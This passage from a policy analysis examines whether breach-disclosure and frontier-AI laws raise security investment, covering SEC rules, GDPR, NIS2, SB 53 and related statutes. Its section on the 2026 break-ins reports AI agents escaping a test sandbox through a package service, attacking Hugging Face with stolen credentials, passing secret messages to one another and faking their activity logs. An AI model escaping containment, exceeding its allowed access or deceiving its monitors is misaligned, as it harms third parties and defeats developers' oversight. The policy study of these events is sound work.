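Any pressure from the rule also depends on whether companies expect the SEC to enforce it. The agency's best-known cybersecurity case was against SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over what they had told investors about its security. The court threw out most of the claims in July 2024 but let a few fraud claims continue, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the remaining claims and cannot bring them again. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), this decision was discretionary and does not necessarily reflect the agency's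 position on other cases.

The case began before the 2023 rule applied, so it did not test Item 1.05 or Item 1C. It did concern the main legal risk of disclosing security practices, which is that a company may face legal action for describing its security as better than it is. That risk gives managers a reason either to improve their security to match the description or to describe it so vaguely that nobody can prove them wrong. The end of the case probably weakens both incentives. However, shareholders can still sue over misleading statements, and the sections with more legal language suggest that vagueness was already a common response.

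Banking and securities trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. Shortly before, Peirce had questioned the four-day deadline in a newspaper interview because companies may have to publish details before they have fully assessed a breach, according to Baker Botts' *SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce Raises Concerns Over Cyber Disclosure Rules*. The petition did not suspend the requirement, which the SEC can remove only by formally amending its rules.

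The SEC has also moved further from using disclosure to influence what companies do. In May 2026 it proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rules, and the announcement in Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) included the principle that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". If the SEC applied this principle to cybersecurity, it would have little reason to require the budget and staffing figures that investors would need to judge a company's security spending.

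## Reporting incidents to regulators instead of the public

Customers and investors don't see confidential incident reports, so any effect on security investment has to come from what officials do. Officials can audit firms and fine those that hide breaches, or use the reports to warn other firms. A warning could lead those firms to spend more on defences, or let them spend less because they know what to look for.

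A confidential report also does not make a firm pay for the harm its breach causes others. *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), by the French data protection authority CNIL, uses the Gordon-Loeb model to illustrate the effect on security spending. A firm that would lose €400,000 from a breach should spend €60,000 on security in its own interest. If the breach would also cost other people €800,000, the best amount for society is about €177,000. CNIL concludes that breach notices alone cannot close this gap and that the law must also set security standards.

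### Why firms keep quiet

Reports help other firms more than the firm that makes them. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, treat information sharing as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten firms could share details of their breaches, and each report costs the reporting firm $100,000 but is worth $20,000 to each of the others. If all ten report, each gains $180,000 from the others' reports and ends up $80,000 better off. But each firm saves $100,000 by not reporting, whatever the others do, so no firm reports.

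Naghizadeh and Liu show that firms can sustain information sharing if they deal with one another repeatedly and can refuse to cooperate with firms that withheld information in the past. But they assume that security spending is fixed, so their model can't show whether sharing changes it.

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme 2015; journal version 2016) models a legal duty to report breaches to an authority, with firms choosing how much to spend on security. In the model, reporting is costly for a firm even if the authority keeps the report secret, because staff have to prepare it. The cost is higher if the authority might publish the breach. Without audits, a firm that hides a breach avoids this cost and runs no risk of being fined, so no firm reports, however large the fine.

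### What audits have to achieve

Let *D* be the cost of reporting a breach, *F* the fine for an unreported one and *a* the chance of an audit. Laube and Böhme assume that an audit always finds the breach, and that the firm then pays both the fine and the cost it had tried to avoid. A firm that hides a breach therefore expects to pay *a* × (*D* + *F*), and it reports if this is at least as much as *D*. The lowest audit rate that makes firms report is

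*a* = *D*/(*D* + *F*)

If reporting costs $200,000 and the fine is $1 million, the authority has to audit one firm in six. If the two amounts are equal, it has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme estimate that a reporting duty covering all of them would need more than 40,000 audits.

With a larger fine, the authority would need fewer audits. If the fine were ten times the cost of reporting, it would need to audit only one firm in 11, or about 7,300 in Germany. But an audit cannot show whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it, so honest firms would sometimes pay the larger fine. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of their breaches, based on tests of intrusion detection systems.

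Without audits, a duty to notify the regulator can make it cheaper for a firm not to look for intruders. With audits at the minimum rate, an unnoticed breach costs the firm as much on average as a reported one, so it gains nothing by not looking.

### When a duty to report lowers total cost

Firms in the model also suffer from one another's breaches. A firm's chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − *P*) × (1 − *g* × *Q*)

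where *P* is the chance that a direct attack on the firm succeeds, *Q* is the same chance for another firm, and *g* is how easily a breach spreads between them. Each firm can reduce its own *P* by spending on security. Reports allow the authority to warn other firms, which reduces *g*.

The table applies Laube and Böhme's formulas to a breach that costs a firm $1 million directly, with a $1 million fine and the lowest audit rate that works. It assumes that warnings would reduce the spread of breaches by 20% if firms reported every breach. The value of *g* is 0.3 for weakly linked firms and 0.8 for closely linked firms.

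| Situation | Security spending per firm | Chance of a breach | Total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly linked, no audits | $326,000 | 45% | $773,000 |
| Weakly linked, reporting costs $200,000 | $401,000 | 35% | $826,000 |
| Weakly linked, reporting costs $20,000 | $341,000 | 42% | $767,000 |
| Closely linked, no audits | $0 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Closely linked, reporting costs $200,000 | $332,000 | 53% | $964,000 |

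When reporting a breach costs weakly linked firms $200,000, enforcement raises their security spending by 23%, or about $75,000, but also raises total cost. They spend more almost entirely because a breach costs them more. The warnings account for only about $6,000 of the increase.

When reporting costs only $20,000, enforcement slightly lowers total cost but raises security spending by less than 5%. Laube and Böhme conclude that a duty to report works best, measured by total cost, when reporting is cheap. Nearly the opposite is true for security investment, because confidential reports cost firms less and so give them much less reason to prevent breaches.

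In this example, closely linked firms spend nothing on security without enforcement, because another firm's breach would probably reach them anyway. Enforcement makes protection worthwhile and lowers total cost. Real firms in this position would almost certainly spend something, but the example shows why a duty to report makes the most sense where breaches spread easily.

The total counts fines as a loss even though the government receives the money, and it leaves out the cost of the audits and the harm to customers. If each breach cost outsiders more than about $570,000, enforcement would lower total cost even for weakly linked firms that pay $200,000 to report.

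Laube and Böhme think laws that require firms to report incidents to regulators are justified only if regulators are good at learning from the reports and passing on the lessons. They found no empirical evidence that regulators do this well.

### How warnings affect other firms' spending

Warnings raise spending in this model because a firm gets more from its own defences when fewer breaches reach it through other firms. By contrast, Naghizadeh and Liu describe a model by Gordon and colleagues in which firms use shared information in place of their own security spending. A duty to share then reduces spending, although it can still leave firms better off overall. In a model by Gal-Or and Ghose, sharing makes customers trust a firm more, and one firm's sharing can encourage another to spend more. That extra spending depends on customers knowing about the sharing, so it is less likely when only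 officials see the reports.

A duty to report could also change what firms buy. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a related model in which firms divide their budgets between detecting and preventing breaches. In this model, firms spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, though some ways of enforcing the duty can shift their priorities towards prevention.

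### The GDPR's 72-hour notice

The GDPR requires an organisation to report a data breach to its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation can send the details later, but it must explain why if the first report is late. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. Failing to keep these records can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

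Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues identify six purposes of the GDPR's breach notices: to let people protect themselves, to let them switch to a competitor, to encourage better security, to help regulators do their work, to improve transparency and to provide statistics. A report sent only to the authority mainly serves the last four. For example, an authority that receives many reports of stolen, unencrypted laptops can warn the industry concerned or investigate it. However, the report may not stay private, because the authority can order the organisation to tell the people affected.

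Nobody knows what share of breaches organisations report, but it probably varies widely between countries. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues used figures that European regulators published in 2020 to calculate the number of reports per 100,000 firms. There were 15,417 in the Netherlands, 3,026 in Germany, 285 in France, 141 in Italy and 54 in Bulgaria. If Italian firms had breaches as often as Dutch firms, they were less than a hundredth as likely to report them. The researchers suggest that firms in some countries may be better at detecting breaches, or more inclined to report doubtful cases. The definition of a breach is broad enough to include a letter sent to the wrong address, so trivial cases may account for some of the difference.

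Reports are also often late. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, calls delay a systemic problem that arises partly because investigators' technical findings don't easily fit the legal reporting format.

The evidence on spending is thin. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues believe that European organisations took security more seriously after the EU adopted the GDPR, and cite a study by Cisco, which sells security products. CNIL points to a survey of French firms with at least ten employees. The share that had updated their security protocols in the past year rose from 14.2% in 2015 to 18.3% in 2019, then fell to 12.1% in 2022. CNIL takes this as a sign that the GDPR reduced underinvestment. But the share was lower in 2022 than before the GDPR, there is no comparison group, and a firm can update a protocol just by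 rewriting a document. At best, the figures suggest that more firms updated their protocols for a short time when the law was new.

No study isolates the effect of confidential reporting on security investment. Kesari found that requiring firms to notify state regulators was associated with less identity theft, but firms in those states also had to tell the public. The rise in British job adverts after 2018 followed a law that introduced larger fines and breach reporting at the same time.

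### What organisations say under the EU's security directives

The EU's network security directives require organisations in critical sectors to report incidents to authorities. The current one, NIS2, adds a requirement to send an early warning within 24 hours. It also requires security measures, such as managing software vulnerabilities and checking suppliers, so a rise in security spending under NIS2 would not show that reporting caused it.

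ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveys these organisations every year. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) reports answers from 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organisations. The median organisation spent €1.5 million on security in 2024, and security took up 9% of IT budgets. Regulatory compliance was a main reason for investing at 70% of organisations. Respondents could evidently give several reasons, since the percentages for all reasons add up to about 250%.

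Most of the recent growth in spending came before NIS2 took effect. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, whose data predate the directive's implementation, found that median security spending doubled from €0.7 million in 2022 to €1.4 million in 2023. The median rose only slightly in 2024. The EU had already adopted the directive, so organisations may have prepared early. But ENISA surveys a sample of organisations each year, and a change in the sample could also raise the median.

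In the same data, spending was similar in the sectors that the first directive already covered and those that NIS2 was about to add, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. If the first directive had greatly increased investment, one might expect the sectors it covered to spend more. However, a bank and a sewage company have different security needs, so this is weak evidence against an effect. Comparing how spending changes in the two groups from now on would be a better test, although it still couldn't separate the effect of the reporting duty from that of the security duties.

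Organisations' later plans can also differ from their earlier expectations. In the survey before NIS2 took effect, 89% of organisations expected to need more security staff to comply. A year later, only 33% planned to hire any in the next 12 months, and security staff had fallen to 10.6% of IT staff, the lowest share since the survey began. Philippou and colleagues suggest that money is going to technology and outside contractors instead, partly because skilled staff are hard to find.

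There is no sign that higher budgets have sped up basic security work such as patching. In the 2025 survey, 28% of organisations took more than three months to install critical patches. Philippou and colleagues say that 63% took a month or longer, but their breakdown adds up to about 60%. The equivalent figure in the 2022 survey was 56%. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of organisation, so patching has not necessarily slowed down.

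### The American rule for critical infrastructure

The United States does not yet have comparable evidence, because CISA's reporting rule under CIRCIA is still awaiting White House review. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later planned to publish the final version in May 2026 (Inside Privacy, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*), then in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House on October 1 (Mascellino). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

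CISA has said it hopes to use incident reports more for warnings than for penalties. On November 9 it introduced a more detailed reporting form that records attackers' methods in standard terms, so that analysts can connect incidents that look unrelated. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, explained that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Such reports could make other operators' existing budgets more effective without increasing them.

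Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the proposed rule's scope and reduce the reporting burden. In Laube and Böhme's model, a lighter burden would make operators more willing to report but would also give them less reason to spend on preventing incidents.

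## What frontier AI statutes make developers disclose about security

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the most capable AI models publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect the models from theft. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages starting that day. These laws go further than the SEC's Item 1C because developers must also follow the practices they publish, but none sets a minimum level of security.

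Frontier AI statutes require developers to describe how they secure model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, beyond the developer's control.

### What a framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a "frontier model", a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would pass that threshold in about 12 days. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

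A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and using outside assessors. The seventh subject is the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

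This item does not cover training code, research secrets or customers' data. The act also leaves "unreleased" undefined. A developer can sell access to a model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, and those weights are unreleased in the ordinary sense. But the act makes developers publish each model's "release date", which seems to mean the day customers can first use it. If "unreleased" means that customers cannot yet use the model, a framework need not describe how the developer protects the weights once the model is on sale. The ordinary sense fits the act's purpose better, since stealing a model's weights is no less dangerous after its launch.

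The tenth subject is the risk from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. This item mattered more in the law's first year than the one on weights.

### Binding promises that the developer chooses

The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a California Legislature analysis. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

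Suppose one developer promises in its framework that two employees must approve every copy of the weights and that outside experts will try to break into its network twice a year. Another promises only to use "appropriate access controls". The first developer breaks the law if it skips one of its two tests, while the second can skip outside tests entirely and still comply. The act therefore creates the most legal risk for the developer that promises the most, which gives developers a reason to promise little or write vaguely.

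Besides requiring developers to publish a framework, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements, as securities law does. The prohibition covers statements about how a developer follows its framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, so a developer that skips a test its framework requires is liable even if it never claimed to have run it.

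The duty could help protect existing security budgets, even if it doesn't increase them, because a developer that has promised two outside tests a year can't quietly cancel one to save money.

That protection is limited, because developers can change their frameworks. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Nothing in the act stops a developer from lowering its standards. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Those promises did not concern the security of weights, but the changes suggest that developers are willing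 to revise inconvenient commitments.

### Redactions

A developer may redact the published framework where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some redaction is sensible, as the SEC also recognised in its 2011 guidance. But the security passages are the easiest part of a framework to justify removing. A reader may learn that a developer has redacted the description of its network controls without learning whether those controls are any good. The act also does not require developers to send the state the unredacted version, so officials would normally see it only if they investigated.

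The redaction rule may slightly reduce the incentive to be vague, because a developer could write precise security commitments for its own staff and publish only an outline. The full framework would presumably still bind the company, but outsiders could not notice a breach of commitments they had not seen.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it violates its own framework, makes a prohibited statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

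A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The maximum penalty under Britain's Data Protection Act is 4% of annual revenue.

The act does not specify how to count violations, which could matter more than the maximum penalty. Suppose a developer has promised monthly outside tests that cost $3 million a year, cancels all twelve, and has a one in four chance of being caught by the Attorney General. If the cancellation is a single violation, the expected penalty is at most $250,000, far less than the cost of the tests. If each missed test is a violation, the maximum penalty is $12 million and the expected penalty can reach $3 million, as much as the tests cost.

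SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less to publish a framework. They must report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General can't seek a civil penalty under SB 53 against a smaller developer that hides an incident.

### What developers must report to the state

Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, it must also produce a yearly summary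 that doesn't identify the companies.

Large frontier developers also send the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

As with other confidential reports, any effect on security investment depends on what officials do with them. It also depends on which incidents count.

### When someone steals the weights

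SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. None of them covers a case in which an intruder breaks into a large frontier developer's network and copies the weights of its newest model, but nobody is injured.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Whether the theft qualifies |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | No, because there is no death or injury |
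| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the model itself has done nothing |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because there is no death or injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No, because the model has not deceived anyone |

The second row needs explaining because the weights could be worth more than $1 billion. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so weights could count. But the incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades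 its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft. A person copying the weights does not meet this condition, because the model itself has done none of these things.

The answer would be less clear if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server without being told to. That would be an escape from the developer's control and perhaps theft. But the developer would still have a copy, and might argue that it had not lost $1 billion in property. A fall in the value of its shares doesn't count as a loss of property.

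No report is therefore due when the developer discovers the theft. The 24-hour duty doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. Suppose the thief sells the weights, and six months later the buyer uses the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The theft has then resulted in a death, and the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering this, which it can do only if it learns that the attackers used its model. The state would hear of the theft only after the kind of harm that an early warning might have helped prevent.

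Other laws could make the developer disclose the break-in sooner. California's breach notification law would apply if the intruder also copied an unencrypted list of Californian employees' names and Social Security numbers. A publicly traded developer that judged the theft to be material would have to report it under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K. A private developer that lost only its model weights would have neither duty.

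The theft could also reveal that the developer had broken its framework, for example by letting one person copy the weights without a second person's approval. The developer would then be liable for a penalty, but SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone about the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

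Whistleblowers are the most promising of these. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act to the Attorney General. To determine which staff are protected, the act uses a wider definition of critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage or loss. An engineer who guards the weights is therefore probably protected when reporting that the company ignored its own rules. The wider definition applies only to these protections, so it does not create a duty to report the theft.

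### The same theft in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed by the state senate, both copy California's definition of a critical safety incident. A theft of model weights that injures nobody therefore isn't reportable under any of the three.

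| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Report due for theft of weights without injury | No | No | No |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred |
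| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's act differs from California's in two ways that could affect what developers publish about security. First, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so a single sentence about appropriate access controls would be harder to defend. Second, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and could also have developers send it their frameworks. The office could arguably use this power to ask for reports of stolen weights even when nobody is injured, though a developer might object that the legislature chose a narrower definition.

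Illinois's law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires a yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Under the senate's text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the act's requirements, which include following the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

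In the stolen-weights example, an auditor could find that the developer had broken its own rules by letting one person copy the weights. The public might then learn of the lapse, perhaps a year after the theft, unless the developer redacted it. But the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A developer that promised only "appropriate" controls could pass with weak ones.

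Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because frontier model developers operate in all three states. A San Francisco company would then have its security practices audited under Illinois law.

### The break-ins of 2026

The first big test of SB 53 involved OpenAI's models breaking into another company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a "sandbox", an isolated system with no open connection to the internet.

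The one exception was an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in it and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and other methods, because they reasoned that it might have the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

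Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports more details from an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The models were running as "agents", programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The statute's text supports this for the first three kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody stole model weights, and there were no known deaths or injuries. An unsupervised cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it also contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

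The fourth kind, deception by a model, is less straightforward. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not seem to cover it, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this sort of evaluation. Faking logs looks like a deceptive way to defeat monitoring, so the case for a report would depend on whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, since agents had escaped, hidden their actions and attacked a real company.

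The official spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, but the office did not change its position afterwards. It told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of its models' misbehaviour by the end of September. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, also lists Google among the companies with recent incidents.

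SB 53's reporting duty did not apply to these break-ins. The public learned of them because companies chose to disclose them or because journalists and victims did. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how the duty affects security investment.

The duty to follow a framework applies whether or not an incident is reportable. If OpenAI promised particular safeguards for its internal use of models and did not keep to them, it could owe a penalty even though no report was due. Mission Local notes that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, so the published investigation can't settle whether OpenAI broke such a promise.

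### Changes to the rules and enforcement

*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported on August 22 that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law. This change of position is some evidence that the hack changed how OpenAI saw regulation, but asking for a stronger law doesn't show that the company spent more on security.

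As part of the state's response, California's governor ordered agencies on August 10 to set up a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in state networks and to appoint an AI cybersecurity officer in every state agency (California Governor's Office, 2026). These measures may raise public spending on security, but they require nothing of AI developers.

The vetoed predecessor of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits, but SB 53 does not. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two bills in September 2026 that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments of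 AI safety risks. Such standards could make assessments more reliable, but they affect security only at developers that undergo an assessment.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Duball reported on October 2 that Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company for details about the security and risks of its models. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". The investigation may not be under SB 53, since Duball's account does not connect the two and the Attorney General also enforces other laws. Even so, it gives other developers a reason to check whether their practices match their frameworks.

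At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Whether developers' security has changed

No one can yet credit SB 53 with an increase in security spending or with any particular new control. The act does not make developers publish their security budgets or staff numbers, so the public cannot compare these figures from before and after January 2026. Within months of the law taking effect, the break-ins also gave developers a strong, separate reason to improve security. In the autumn, OpenAI and other developers made nonbinding commitments to the White House on internal oversight and independent audits. An improvement in late 2026 could have come from the law, the break-ins, these commitments, or the Attorney General's investigation.

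According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already wrote and published frameworks as an industry practice, although not all of them reported enough. For these companies, the main change in January 2026 was that violating their frameworks became illegal.

This makes it hard to learn much from comparing the frameworks' wording before and after that date. A developer may have added a longer passage on weights only because the act lists the subject. If its old framework promised two-person approval for every copy of the weights and the new one promises "strong access controls", the developer may have dropped the safeguard, or its lawyers may have removed the detail while its engineers kept the safeguard in place. Redactions make the comparison harder still, since a developer with better defences may have more to redact.

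Better evidence of investment would be new commitments that cost money and that an outsider could check, such as a fixed number of break-in tests a year or a deadline for repairing serious flaws. Readers would also need to know when the developer adopted each one, because a control adopted in 2025 and first described in 2026 would show that the law had increased disclosure, not investment.

The drafters may not regard this as a failure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 aims to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, while leaving companies to design their own precautions. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. If the state asks for specific descriptions of how developers protect model weights, their binding promises will become more specific too, unless they respond by promising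 less.

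## Whether the evidence applies to frontier AI developers

Nobody has measured whether disclosure makes frontier developers spend more on security, so any forecast has to rely on evidence from retailers, hospitals and other ordinary companies. Disclosure raises security investment only if every step linking it to the budget works. The table compares those steps for a developer protecting its model weights.

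| Step | Case for disclosure, compared with a retailer or hospital | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm detects a theft | Weaker | The original weights stay in place, and no customer reports fraud |
| The firm discloses the theft | Weaker | The AI statutes require no report of a theft that injures nobody |
| Outsiders read about its security | Stronger | Specialists have only a few frameworks to compare |
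| Outsiders can judge its security | About the same | Readers cannot inspect the network |
| Customers impose a cost | Weaker | The model they pay for still works |
| Investors impose a cost | Mixed | The sums are huge, but OpenAI is private and Anthropic's founders control the vote |
| Officials and employees impose a cost | Stronger | Breaking a published promise is illegal, and staff can report it |
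| Managers pay for prevention | Mixed | Developers have the money, but disclosure adds little to their existing reasons to spend it |

The first two steps matter only for disclosing thefts. Developers must publish their frameworks whether or not anyone has stolen anything.

### Whether a developer would notice a theft

Retailers often learn of a card theft from outsiders, because thieves have to use the cards to profit from them. If a foreign government copies a model and runs it on its own computers, outsiders may see no sign of the theft.

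Detection can depend on the victim. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the 2026 attack days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the same agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. If someone copies a developer's weights, there may be no other victim to notice and report the theft.

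Model weights are large, so they take a long time to copy. Over a connection limited to 100 megabits a second, a hypothetical model with two trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take almost two days to copy, while a list of 50 million customers, at 100 bytes each, would take less than seven minutes. A developer that limits and monitors its outgoing traffic may therefore have a better chance of stopping a theft than a retailer does.

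Confidential reporting could work fairly well for frontier AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that the state's governor convened, finds that incident reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. Theft by a foreign state is one such risk. The report also warns that companies must be able to detect an incident before they can report it, and that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory.

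### Who can judge a security description

Researchers, journalists, rival developers and nonprofits that rate AI companies all have reasons to read developers' frameworks, and they are better equipped to judge what they read than most people who receive breach letters. One specialist could compare every large developer's framework in a few days. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure partly because people outside government are often the first to identify a technology's harms.

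Readers of AI developers' disclosures can compare what developers report, but not how well they protect their model weights. A 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues gave 14 developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. A developer could raise its score by describing weak precautions in full. Bommasani and colleagues also say it was unclear whether leading developers used several known protections for weights, such as systems for detecting insider threats. A law could require yes-or-no answers about such protections, but SB 53 requires only a description.

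Anyone with access to a chatbot can test how it behaves. Bommasani and colleagues count this as a major strength of outside assessment, because thousands of people are willing to look for flaws. This doesn't apply to the security of model weights, because outsiders can't legally test a developer's network without permission. Only employees and invited assessors can check whether a developer's description of its security is true.

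### What customers and outsiders lose

If a developer's model weights are stolen, its customers still get the same answers at the same price, so they have even less reason to leave than Home Depot's shoppers had. Business customers may worry that a thief who reached the weights could also reach their data. Businesses provide most of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). They can demand better security in their contracts, though they will care mainly about their own data.

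Much of the harm could fall on people who never dealt with the developer, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with a stolen model. Victims would have to prove which model the attackers used before holding its developer responsible. Insurance may not cover their losses. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its share offering that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

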